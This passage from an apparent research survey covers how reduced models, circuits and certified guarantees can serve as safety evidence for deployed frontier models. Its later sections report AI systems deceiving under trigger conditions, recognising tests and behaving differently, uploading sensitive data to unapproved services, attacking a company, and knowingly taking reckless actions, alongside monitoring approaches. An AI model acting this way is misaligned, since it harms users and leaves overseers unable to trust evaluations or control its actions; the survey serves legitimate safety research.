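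With this procedure, the explanations reached more than 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanations and cost up to 88% less. They also helped repair prompts. The researchers added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy in classifying the tone of sentences fell below 80%. Removing the examples that the cheap model's explanations marked as harmful restored accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% by using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% by removing examples at random.

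The researchers repeated the comparison on three further datasets, but they did not screen a model on one kind of text and then use it on another. The only unusual inputs were the copies with missing words. A new kind of text requires repeating the screening with new answers from the target. The researchers also caution that cheap and expensive models may agree less on tasks that need difficult reasoning.

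In the third study, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) scored how important each attention head and MLP in a small model was for a task, and trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the parts of a larger model. During training, they kept the larger model's highest-scoring parts close to their normal values, replaced the values of the other parts with those from an altered prompt, and adjusted the matrix until the larger model behaved almost as usual. They judged the resulting circuits by their logit-margin score, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

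On a multiple-choice task, circuits transferred from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for circuits found directly in the larger model. The researchers report this as 103% recovery. Recovery was 45% to 50% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 28% to 33% for pairs of Qwen 2.5 models. These percentages overstate the benefit of transfer, because an untrained matrix already scored about 0.25. For the smallest Qwen pair, the transferred circuit scored 0.30, against 0.25 for the untrained matrix and 1.07 for the direct method, so the transfer added very little. The 103% is also high because the direct method scored only 0.47 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 1.02 on the 8-billion one.

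Shao and colleagues tested a real change of task by training the matrix on five tasks and evaluating it on the sixth. For the smallest Llama pair, the average score was 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the direct method. This is some evidence that the correspondence between the two models is not specific to one task. However, the small model's scores still came from the new task, and training the matrix requires the larger model's activations, so an auditor outside the company cannot use the method.

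### Why these results are compatible

Khaddaj and colleagues compare ten training datasets by average loss over a whole test set. This average can hide differences between models. Two models can both do best on SQuAD after training on the same dataset and still rely on different sentences to answer a given question. On individual test examples, the researchers found that the small and large models agreed on most of those from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, but less well on those from SQuAD.

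Liu and colleagues and Chlenski and colleagues measure different things, although their results seem to conflict most directly because both remove parts of a text. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the first model's probability of "true" from 99% to 90% and doesn't affect the second model, while removing another sentence does the reverse. Both models still answer "true" every time, so a measure that compares answers would show perfect agreement, even though the models' attributions do not match at all. Liu and colleagues also use the surrogate only where both models agree on the answer, and Chlenski and colleagues likewise found higher attribution fidelity when both models were right.

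Shao and colleagues experiment on a large model to learn how its parts correspond to those of a small one, rather than assuming the two models are alike. This is why their method can work where simply reading an open model would fail.

The favourable results are least helpful where the closed model makes mistakes. When a target gave a wrong answer and Qwen 2.5 14B gave the right one, the two models picked the same most important sentence in only 40% to 49% of the high-support questions, no better than on the remaining questions. When both gave the same wrong answer, they picked the same sentence 66% to 80% of the time. The procedure of Liu and colleagues sends every disagreement back to the expensive model, so it leaves out the mistakes that the cheap model doesn't share. An auditor can learn from an open model why a closed model makes an error that both make, but has to query the closed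 model to find its other errors.

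## What theory can guarantee beyond the tested inputs

The comparisons so far cover only tested inputs. A mathematical bound can also cover untested inputs, but it always rests on an assumption about how those relate to the tested ones. The available methods give guarantees about different things, such as how often two models disagree, which parts belong in a circuit, or how accurate the target is.

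### Sampling

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random, runs the target and a reduced model on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ = 0.1% and smaller for any higher rate. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than about 0.1% of prompts. For $n$ prompts without a disagreement, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

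This works for models of any size, and the auditor needs no access to their internals. But the prompts must be independent draws, and the auditor must choose the reduced model before seeing the results. If the auditor tries 20 reduced models on the same prompts and keeps one that never disagreed, the limit rises to about 0.2%, because each of the 20 could have passed by luck.

The bound is also less useful than it looks for finding out how often the target fails. The target can fail only where the reduced model also fails or where the two disagree, so

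$$\text{target's failure rate} \le \text{reduced model's failure rate} + \text{disagreement rate}$$

Even if an auditor ran the reduced model on a million more prompts and found no failures, the bound on the target's failure rate would still include the 0.1% disagreement term. The auditor has already run the target on 3,000 prompts, and if it didn't fail on any of them, those runs alone give the same 0.1% limit. The reduced model therefore doesn't improve the bound, but the auditor can still use it to find prompts on which to test the target.

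### When the mix of inputs changes

The 0.1% limit applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if the models disagree on $x$ and 0 otherwise. If no input is more than $W$ times as frequent in deployment as in testing, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; \sum_x W P(x)\,e(x) \;=\; W \sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

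so the disagreement rate in deployment is at most $W$ times the rate in testing. With a limit of 0.1% and $W$ = 50, it is at most 5%.

The worst case can occur. Suppose the models agree on every English prompt and disagree on every Portuguese one. If Portuguese prompts make up 0.1% of the test set and 5% of deployment, the disagreement rate rises from 0.1% to 5%. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% in deployment with $W$ = 50, the auditor would need 150,000 test prompts without a disagreement.

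$W$ is the largest ratio for any single input, so for text it is usually far above 50. Take a prompt of 100 words, each of which is 10% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the words before it. The whole prompt is then $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely, and the bound exceeds 100%. An auditor can avoid this by comparing how common each kind of prompt is, such as prompts in Portuguese, but must then assume that the disagreement rate within each kind stays the same. Rare kinds also need samples of their own. Three Portuguese prompts without a disagreement show only that the rate for Portuguese is below about 63%, while 300 show that it is below about 1%.

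The bound does not cover inputs that testing could never produce. If the test set consists of single questions and users hold long conversations with attached files, then $P(x)$ is zero for those conversations and no finite $W$ exists. The auditor can only assume the worst about these conversations and add their share of use to the bound. If they make up 10% of use, and $W$ is 50 for the rest, the bound rises from 5% to 15%.

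Nobody can calculate $W$ or this share without data on how people use the system, which developers mostly get after release. Users who search for jailbreaks make the problem worse, because they deliberately make rare prompts common.

### Causal abstraction

Disagreement rates describe only outputs. Causal abstraction is a framework for stating what it means for a simple model to describe the target's internal steps as well. Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. It needs two maps. The state map $\tau$ translates the target's activations into the variables of the simpler model. The intervention map $\omega$ translates a change to one of those variables into the corresponding change inside the target. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes the requirement for a target $M$ and a simpler model $R$, which in the exact case is

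$$\tau\big(\mathrm{State}(M, x, \omega(i))\big) = \mathrm{State}(R, x, i)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$. The left side changes the target and then translates the result. The right side makes the matching change in the simpler model. Both routes must lead to the same state.

For example, a simple model of a network that adds three numbers might add the first two to get a subtotal, then add the third. On the input 1, 2, 3, the subtotal is 3 and the answer is 6. On the input 4, 5, 6, the subtotal is 9. If a researcher sets the simple model's subtotal to 9 on the input 1, 2, 3, it outputs 12. The researcher then copies the neurons that supposedly hold the subtotal from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 2, 3. If the network also outputs 12, the simple model has passed one test. If the network still outputs 6, those neurons don't hold the subtotal, even if the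 network and the simple model agree on every sum.

Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. For a pruned network, the state map keeps the activations of the remaining neurons, and the swap exchanges those activations in both models. Perturbation tests of transcoder-based models apply the same idea but do not require an exact match.

Such tests create internal states that no test prompt produced, such as a subtotal of 9 together with a third number of 3. Passing them gives more reason to expect agreement on new inputs than matching outputs does. But the swapped values come from inputs that the researcher chose. If none of the numbers is above 10, no swap produces a subtotal above 20. The result also depends on the maps. If the state map is complicated enough to do the addition itself, a match may show what the map can compute rather than what the network does.

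*Causal scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, was an early way to test such claims on real networks. The researcher first writes down what each part of the network is supposed to depend on. In the name task, the claim might be that one attention head depends only on which name occurs twice. The researcher then replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt that repeats the same name but has a different place, gift and second person. If the claim is right, the swap should not affect the answer. The researcher makes such swaps throughout the network and measures how much of its original performance remains.

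A vague claim passes this test easily. For example, if a researcher claims that every head depends on the whole prompt, there is nothing to swap and performance doesn't change. The result is also an average, so it can be good even when the swaps hurt performance on some prompts.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers usually report the result of such swaps as a single average over a few thousand trials. They often look at the results as they come in, stop when the average seems good enough, or search for failures. Any of these makes an ordinary margin of error invalid, but Asiaee's method gives a margin that remains valid in all three cases.

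In each trial, the auditor draws an input and a second input to supply the swapped values, then randomly chooses which internal values to swap. The auditor runs the reduced and original models with matching swaps and scores the trial between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. The method certifies the average score over all the inputs and swaps that the auditor's sampling rule could produce. Fidelity is 1 minus that average.

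For a number of trials $n$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the measured average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 5,000 trials and 95% confidence, this is 0.019. An auditor who checks after every trial has many chances to be misled, so Asiaee divides the permitted 5% error among all the checks. The check after trial $n$ gets a share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$ because the sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$. The chance that the interval is ever wrong is then at most 5%, however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. In exchange, the margin after 5,000 trials grows to 0.046.

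A method based on betting gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each trial that this value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject every value whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than the Hoeffding version.

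Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The table shows results for three reduced versions that keep 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each kept neuron had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped, so about 26 or 128 neurons were swapped per trial.

| How the layer was reduced | Fidelity, 10% swapped | Trials to certify at least 0.90 | Fidelity, 50% swapped |
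|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neurons that vary least | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Replace neurons with linear functions of others | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Remove random neurons | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

With half the neurons swapped, none of the reduced networks could be certified at 0.90. A claim that one of them is "99% faithful" is therefore true only for mild swaps. Asiaee recommends reporting several severities, but nobody knows which severity corresponds to a given change in deployment inputs. A new kind of input changes many activations together, and random swaps may not resemble that change.

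Asiaee also lets the auditor concentrate on swaps that seem likely to cause failures while still estimating the average over the original distribution. The auditor draws, say, 70% of the swaps from the original distribution and 30% from the suspicious ones, then weights each trial to correct for the imbalance. No swap can then be more than 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as frequent in the original distribution as in the sample. This is the ratio $W$ again, but here the auditor controls it. The approach is better for finding failures than for certifying a good model. Certifying the best of the three networks took 131 trials this way, instead of 64.

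On the name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee started with altered prompts and restored the original activations of between 3 and 13 attention heads. This recovered 96% to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. For the 13-head circuit, 357 trials were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 95%. The score is capped at 1, which hides any case where the restored preference exceeds the original, and a certified average would not reveal whether a circuit fails to reproduce the model's rare mistakes.

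The auditor can make the swaps as severe as they like, but the inputs must come from one declared distribution. If that distribution changes, the bound with $W$ also applies. A certified fidelity of 0.95 allows 5% disagreement, and if $W$ is 20, the allowed disagreement rises to 100%.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a circuit can change when researchers use slightly different examples to find it. Its guarantee covers which parts belong to the circuit, and holds for every set of examples that differs from the original by up to $r$ additions, removals or replacements.

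The certification procedure deletes each example with probability $p_{del}$, runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part belongs to the certified circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, with allowance for sampling error. If more than that share exclude it, the part is certified as outside. Otherwise, the procedure leaves the part out without certifying it either way.

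The guarantee works because a run cannot be affected by an example that it deleted. If someone changes $r$ examples, the chance that a run deletes all of them is $p_{del}^{\,r}$, so the share of runs that include a part can fall by at most $1 - p_{del}^{\,r}$. A part that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{del}^{\,r})$ is at least one half, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

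The settings for images, $\tau$ = 0.95 and $p_{del}$ = 0.6, give $r$ = 1. Raising $p_{del}$ to 0.99 gives $r$ = 59. The proof shows that the majority can't flip, but the share may still drop below $\tau$, and a rerun on the changed examples would then leave the part out. Large values of $r$ also require very small samples. For a set of 100 prompts, the size of the training sets Anani and colleagues describe for language tasks, deleting 99% leaves about one prompt per run.

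The researchers then tested whether these circuits worked on unfamiliar inputs. They used 50 photographs per class to find circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. They tested each circuit on blurred photographs, objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A). For GPT-2 small, they added distracting text to the prompts of three tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

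| Test inputs | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| Blurred photographs | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| Unusual settings | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Photographs that fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| Name task with distracting text | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Harder name task with distracting text | 79 | 85 | 91 |
| Later-year task with distracting text | 100 | 100 | 100 |

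The certified circuits were also smaller. On the blurred photographs, for example, they kept 42% of the network's channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits. The certified method took about 2.4 seconds per class, and the ordinary method took 1 second. The researchers kept the difference this small by storing and reusing most of the computation.

Anani and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better and leave out misleading cues, such as a wrist next to a watch. That may be true, but an auditor needs a circuit that behaves like the full model, and these circuits don't. On the photographs that fool classifiers, the full model is right 7% of the time and the circuit 94%, so they can give the same answer on at most 13% of the images.

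The accuracy figures also overstate performance, because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. They also report each circuit at the size that scored best on each test set, which an auditor could not choose without labelled examples from deployment. The certificate covers only the examples used to discover the circuit and does not cover new inputs.

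### Proofs over a region of inputs

Neural-network verification can give guarantees for inputs that nobody has tested. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range for each of its inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges. It follows the ranges through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on the output, and splits the problem into smaller cases if the limits are too loose to prove the property.

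Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to find circuits that provably match their network. They place the network and a copy of the circuit side by side and feed both the same input. The verifier must prove that the two outputs for the correct class never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches.

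The baseline was the same search using only sampled images. The experiments used three images per circuit, and the region included every image whose pixel values differ from those of one of the three by at most a small amount. The table shows how often the circuits from the sampling method matched throughout the region, and how long it took to find a proven circuit.

| Task | Removable parts | Largest change to a pixel value | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Time for a proven circuit |
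|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.010 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

The sampling method took less than a third of a second per circuit, and its circuits were slightly smaller, averaging 12.6 neurons for the digits compared with 15.8 for the proven circuits. So a few more parts can be enough to guarantee that a circuit doesn't fail close to the tested images.

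Proofs that cover larger regions require larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel values in the digit images to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proven circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons and took 1,700 seconds to find. A circuit with nearly all of the network's neurons is no easier to understand than the network. Even the larger region contains only slightly altered copies of three images, so a digit in unfamiliar handwriting would be outside it.

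The main experiments also limit only how much the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's, by 2.0 for digits and 5.0 for traffic signs, so another class could still score higher. In a stricter test, the circuit had to keep at least half of the network's lead for the correct digit over the runner-up. Of the sampled circuits, 73% did this throughout the region, and the researchers again found circuits that were proven to do so.

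The values that replace removed parts cause a similar problem. Hadad and colleagues let these values vary over everything the parts could produce for slightly altered images. Circuits found by replacing removed parts with zero matched the full model throughout this range in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found by using averages instead did so in 33% to 63%. Circuits found with the verifier matched every time, but each one took about 90 minutes to find for CIFAR-10.

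Proving that a circuit matches the target on every input doesn't establish that the target uses that circuit. In a toy example from the same paper, a network with six parts always outputs its second input. One part computes this alone, and two other parts compute it together. Both circuits match the network on all possible inputs, so even a complete proof of the match doesn't identify a unique circuit.

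Computing time is the main obstacle. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the largest of the four networks has about 270,000 weights, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. Verifying such networks exactly is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. The researchers limited each query to 45 seconds, and between 1% and 5% of their checks on sampled circuits ended without an answer.

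### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses a reduced model as a step in proving a guarantee about the target model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

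The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the model works. The researchers found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. They proved that if a model of this type is right on certain simplified inputs, it is also right on the original ones. The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking them takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

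Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler versions. The researchers assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt the model most, rather than setting them to an average. If the simplified model is still right on an input, the original model must be right too, so the simplified model's accuracy is a lower limit on the original's. One such proof takes $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. Without combining two of the terms more carefully, the guarantee falls to 34.9%, and some proofs guarantee practically nothing.

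The limits are loose because the proofs add up small errors that cancel out in the real model. In these models, one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes the grid of attention scores almost perfectly. But the model computes the grid by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, which would be a serious problem for models with many layers.

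The approach scales to longer inputs. For 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the proof with simplified inputs takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy. Such proofs are much harder for larger models, and the researchers expect progress to depend on whether people can understand those models well enough to write them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

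The proof covers all possible inputs, so a shift can't introduce one that it left out, but it can still make the limit useless. The head copies numbers reliably only if they are larger than about 6. Inputs in which all four numbers are smaller than that make up about 0.01% of the total, so they hardly affect the average accuracy. But the 95.3% doesn't apply if someone uses the model to compare only small numbers.

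### How the guarantees compare

| Guarantee | Object certified | Inputs covered | Largest model | Assumption most likely to fail in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Rate of disagreement with the target | The distribution sampled | Any that the auditor can run | Users send the same mix of prompts |
| Frequency ratio | The same rate after a shift | Any mix in which no input is more than $W$ times as frequent | Any that the auditor can run | $W$ is known and small |
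| Certified Interventional Fidelity | Average score under random swaps | The declared inputs and swaps | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | New inputs change the activations as the swaps did |
| Certified Circuits | Which parts are in the circuit | Small edits to the discovery examples | GPT-2 small | A stable circuit behaves like the target |
| Verified circuits | Largest difference in output | Every input close to the chosen ones | About 270,000 weights | New inputs are close to the chosen ones |
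| Compact proofs | The target's accuracy | All possible inputs, equally weighted | About 8,300 weights | Errors fall on inputs that remain rare |

Existing methods can cover inputs beyond a sample without assuming how often those inputs occur, but only for networks hundreds of times smaller than GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by current standards. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with estimates of how errors typically combine, and Hadad and colleagues mention probabilistic guarantees as a future direction. Either could make larger models manageable, but both would depend on which inputs are typical, and a shift in deployment changes which inputs those are.

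## Using reduced models as evidence about deployed frontier systems

Existing proofs cover only networks far smaller than a frontier model, so a developer has to build an argument that such a model is safe from several weaker kinds of evidence. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power call a written argument of this kind a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic has adopted, also requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A finding about a reduced model concerns a different model from the deployed one, usually on a narrow set of prompts, so using the finding in a safety case takes several further steps.

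### From a clean search to a safe system

Suppose an auditor builds a reduced model of a coding assistant, searches it for a mechanism that hides information from users, and finds none. The auditor has to make five inferences to conclude from this that the deployed assistant is safe.

| Inference | What would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no such mechanism, so the reduced model has none | The same search finds mechanisms that someone planted | The mechanism is spread over many parts, or its parts have harmless-looking labels |
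| The reduced model has none, so the target has none on the tested inputs | Both models respond alike when the auditor changes matching internal parts | The mechanism is in a part that the reduction dropped |
| The target has none on the tested inputs, so it uses none in deployment | Tests on recorded deployment inputs | Only long or rare inputs trigger the mechanism |
| The target doesn't use the mechanism, so it doesn't hide information | Tests of the target's behaviour | Another mechanism has the same effect |
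| The target doesn't hide information, so the deployed system is safe | Tests for other harms, on the exact version and with the tools that users get | The system does harm in some other way |

If each inference had a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 59%. Raising one of them to 99% would raise that chance only to 65%. The assistant may still be safe if the argument fails, but the auditor would need other evidence to conclude that it is.

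Tests of the target's behaviour support the later steps directly, without any reduced model. The reason to look inside a model is that it can behave well on every test for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to deceive only under certain conditions. Standard behavioural tests missed the deception, but other researchers detected it in the models' activations. Searching for mechanisms is therefore most useful where behavioural tests are weakest, provided the mechanism also appears in the reduced model.

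### The proxy fidelity problem

Barez and colleagues call a simpler stand-in for a model's internal computation a *proxy model*. The *proxy fidelity problem* is how to establish that the proxy has learned the original model's mechanisms and doesn't merely reproduce its behaviour. They consider this problem open and expect it to become more serious as researchers rely more on transcoders and sparse autoencoders.

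The problem is worse when the search covers only part of the proxy. In one hypothetical case, a safety team examines the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team never examined those. Choosing features by their labels assumes that the labels are right, which the search was partly meant to test.

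Barez and colleagues suggest two ways forward. The first is to treat the proxy as a simplified causal account of the target and test it with interchange interventions, which swap matching internal values in both models. Researchers can also train the proxy to respond to these swaps as the target does. That should produce better proxies, but the swaps used in training no longer provide an independent test, so the auditor has to reserve other swaps for testing, preferably of a different kind. The second is to derive a mathematical limit on how far the internal computation of two models can differ, given how well the proxy reconstructs the target's activations. The experiments on small transformers give reason to doubt that such a limit would be tight, because an autoencoder reconstructed its target well even though its directions were largely wrong.

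Even a careful explanation of a complete small network can turn out to be wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks that learned group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. In 2023, researchers described the algorithm the networks had learned. Another team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete. All three teams studied the networks directly, so the disagreement did not come from a poor proxy.

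An auditor can still put a rough number on what a clean search is worth. The auditor trains known mechanisms into copies of the target, builds a reduced model of each copy in the usual way, and counts how often the search finds the planted mechanism. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the target has a deception mechanism. If the search finds 80% of planted ones, a clean result lowers that chance to

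$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

If it finds only 30%, the chance falls to 7.2%, so the search has barely changed the estimate. As in the stroke audit, the weakness is that planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

### Agents in use and agents under test

Researchers fit and check most reduced language models on short prompts, often ones with a single correct next word. Many frontier models now work as *agents*, which carry out a task by choosing one action after another, such as editing a file or running a program. Each action and its result become part of the input the model uses to choose the next action.

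Small disagreements therefore add up. If a reduced model chooses the same action as its target 99% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, the chance that the two agree on 200 actions in a row is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. After the first disagreement they are working in different situations, so comparing their later actions means little. The auditor can avoid this by giving the reduced model the record of the target's session and comparing one action at a time. But this measures agreement only in situations the target has already reached, and it can't predict which situations the target will reach next. The exact local replacement models are even more restricted, because explaining a session of 200 actions would take at least 200 of them.

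Long sessions also produce failures that short tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and the staff saw failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and restored limited access. A reduced model that matched the target perfectly on the original tests would not have revealed these failures.

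The most important failures may also be rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from the company's employees. One example is uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An auditor who tried 400 random tasks of this kind would have a 37% chance of seeing no such case. A reduced model could agree with GPT-5.6 Sol on 99.5% of tasks and still reproduce none of these cases.

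An agent's tools also bring new material into its input, such as log files, error messages and web pages, some of it written by people who want to manipulate the agent. A transcoder trained on ordinary text may reconstruct the activations on such material badly. Barez and colleagues point out that tools that read a model's internals can fail under distribution shift without raising an error, for example when a monitor's features no longer track the right concept. They recommend that developers keep evaluating these tools on live deployment data.

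### When the target recognises a test

The shift from tests to deployment has a further component if the target can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Let $t$ be 1 when the target treats an input $x$ as a test and 0 when it doesn't, and write its behaviour as $M(x,t)$. If it recognises every test, then every comparison before release has $t=1$. A reduced model with

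$$R(x) = M(x,1)$$

on all test inputs is perfectly faithful, whatever the target does when $t=0$.

Circuit discovery would probably also discard the parts that carry this signal. Replacing a part's activations with their average, or with activations from another prompt, removes only information that varies between prompts, and $t$ is the same on every test. Adding more test prompts would not fix this unless the target treated some of them as real.

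Models recognise tests only imperfectly, and the effects of that recognition are hard to predict. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, which compared how six models behaved on a safety test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

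All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows someone is checking. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's behaviour depended on what it thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the input. An ambiguous scenario could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure, so these figures alone don't prove that the guess made the difference. The researchers also caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

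According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. An auditor could therefore have used the scores to rank the models, but not to estimate how often each would fail. The same limit would apply to a reduced model that reproduced the test scores exactly.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. According to All Things How, a website summarising Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the basic behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. However, when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Intervening on the target in this way is a more direct check than any comparison on test prompts, because it tries to set $t$ to 0. But it doesn't reproduce deployment, and suppressing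 a representation can disturb other computation, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of equally large changes in random directions.

The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look designed, so a setting that seems realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A test set that was good enough for fitting a reduced model of one generation may therefore be unsuitable for the next.

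### What developers do now

Developers also use stand-ins, but OpenAI's mostly represent the situation rather than the model. OpenAI calls its tests proxies because nobody can put a model into every possible environment. It describes three approaches: fixed tests for known faults, observation during training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour by changing tasks and watching the model's response. All three examine the full model rather than a reduced one.

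*Deployment simulation* comes closest of these to a test on deployment inputs. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and lets a different model continue from the same point as the original. For coding tasks, a separate language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original tool calls, so the new model can take actions that the original never took. But mistakes in the simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. OpenAI accepts that it needs to check whether the results still predict behaviour in live use.

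An auditor could use the same recorded conversations to compare a reduced model with its target. The target would run on each recorded context anyway, so the extra work would be building and running the reduced model. The auditor would learn how often the two agree on deployment inputs, and whether they still agree in the rare sessions where the target misbehaves.

Developers also look inside the full model. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its use of activation classifiers, which check the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the monitored models' use of computing power. The classifiers read the running model itself, so they avoid the proxy fidelity problem,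 but they can still be wrong on new kinds of activity.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 draws a stronger conclusion from interpretability analyses, which is that the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. It is easier to show that an internal signal accompanies such actions than to show that the signal amounts to awareness or affects what the model does next. The claim about awareness needs the same checks as a claim about a transcoder feature, even though it concerns the full model.

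OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. The outline in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

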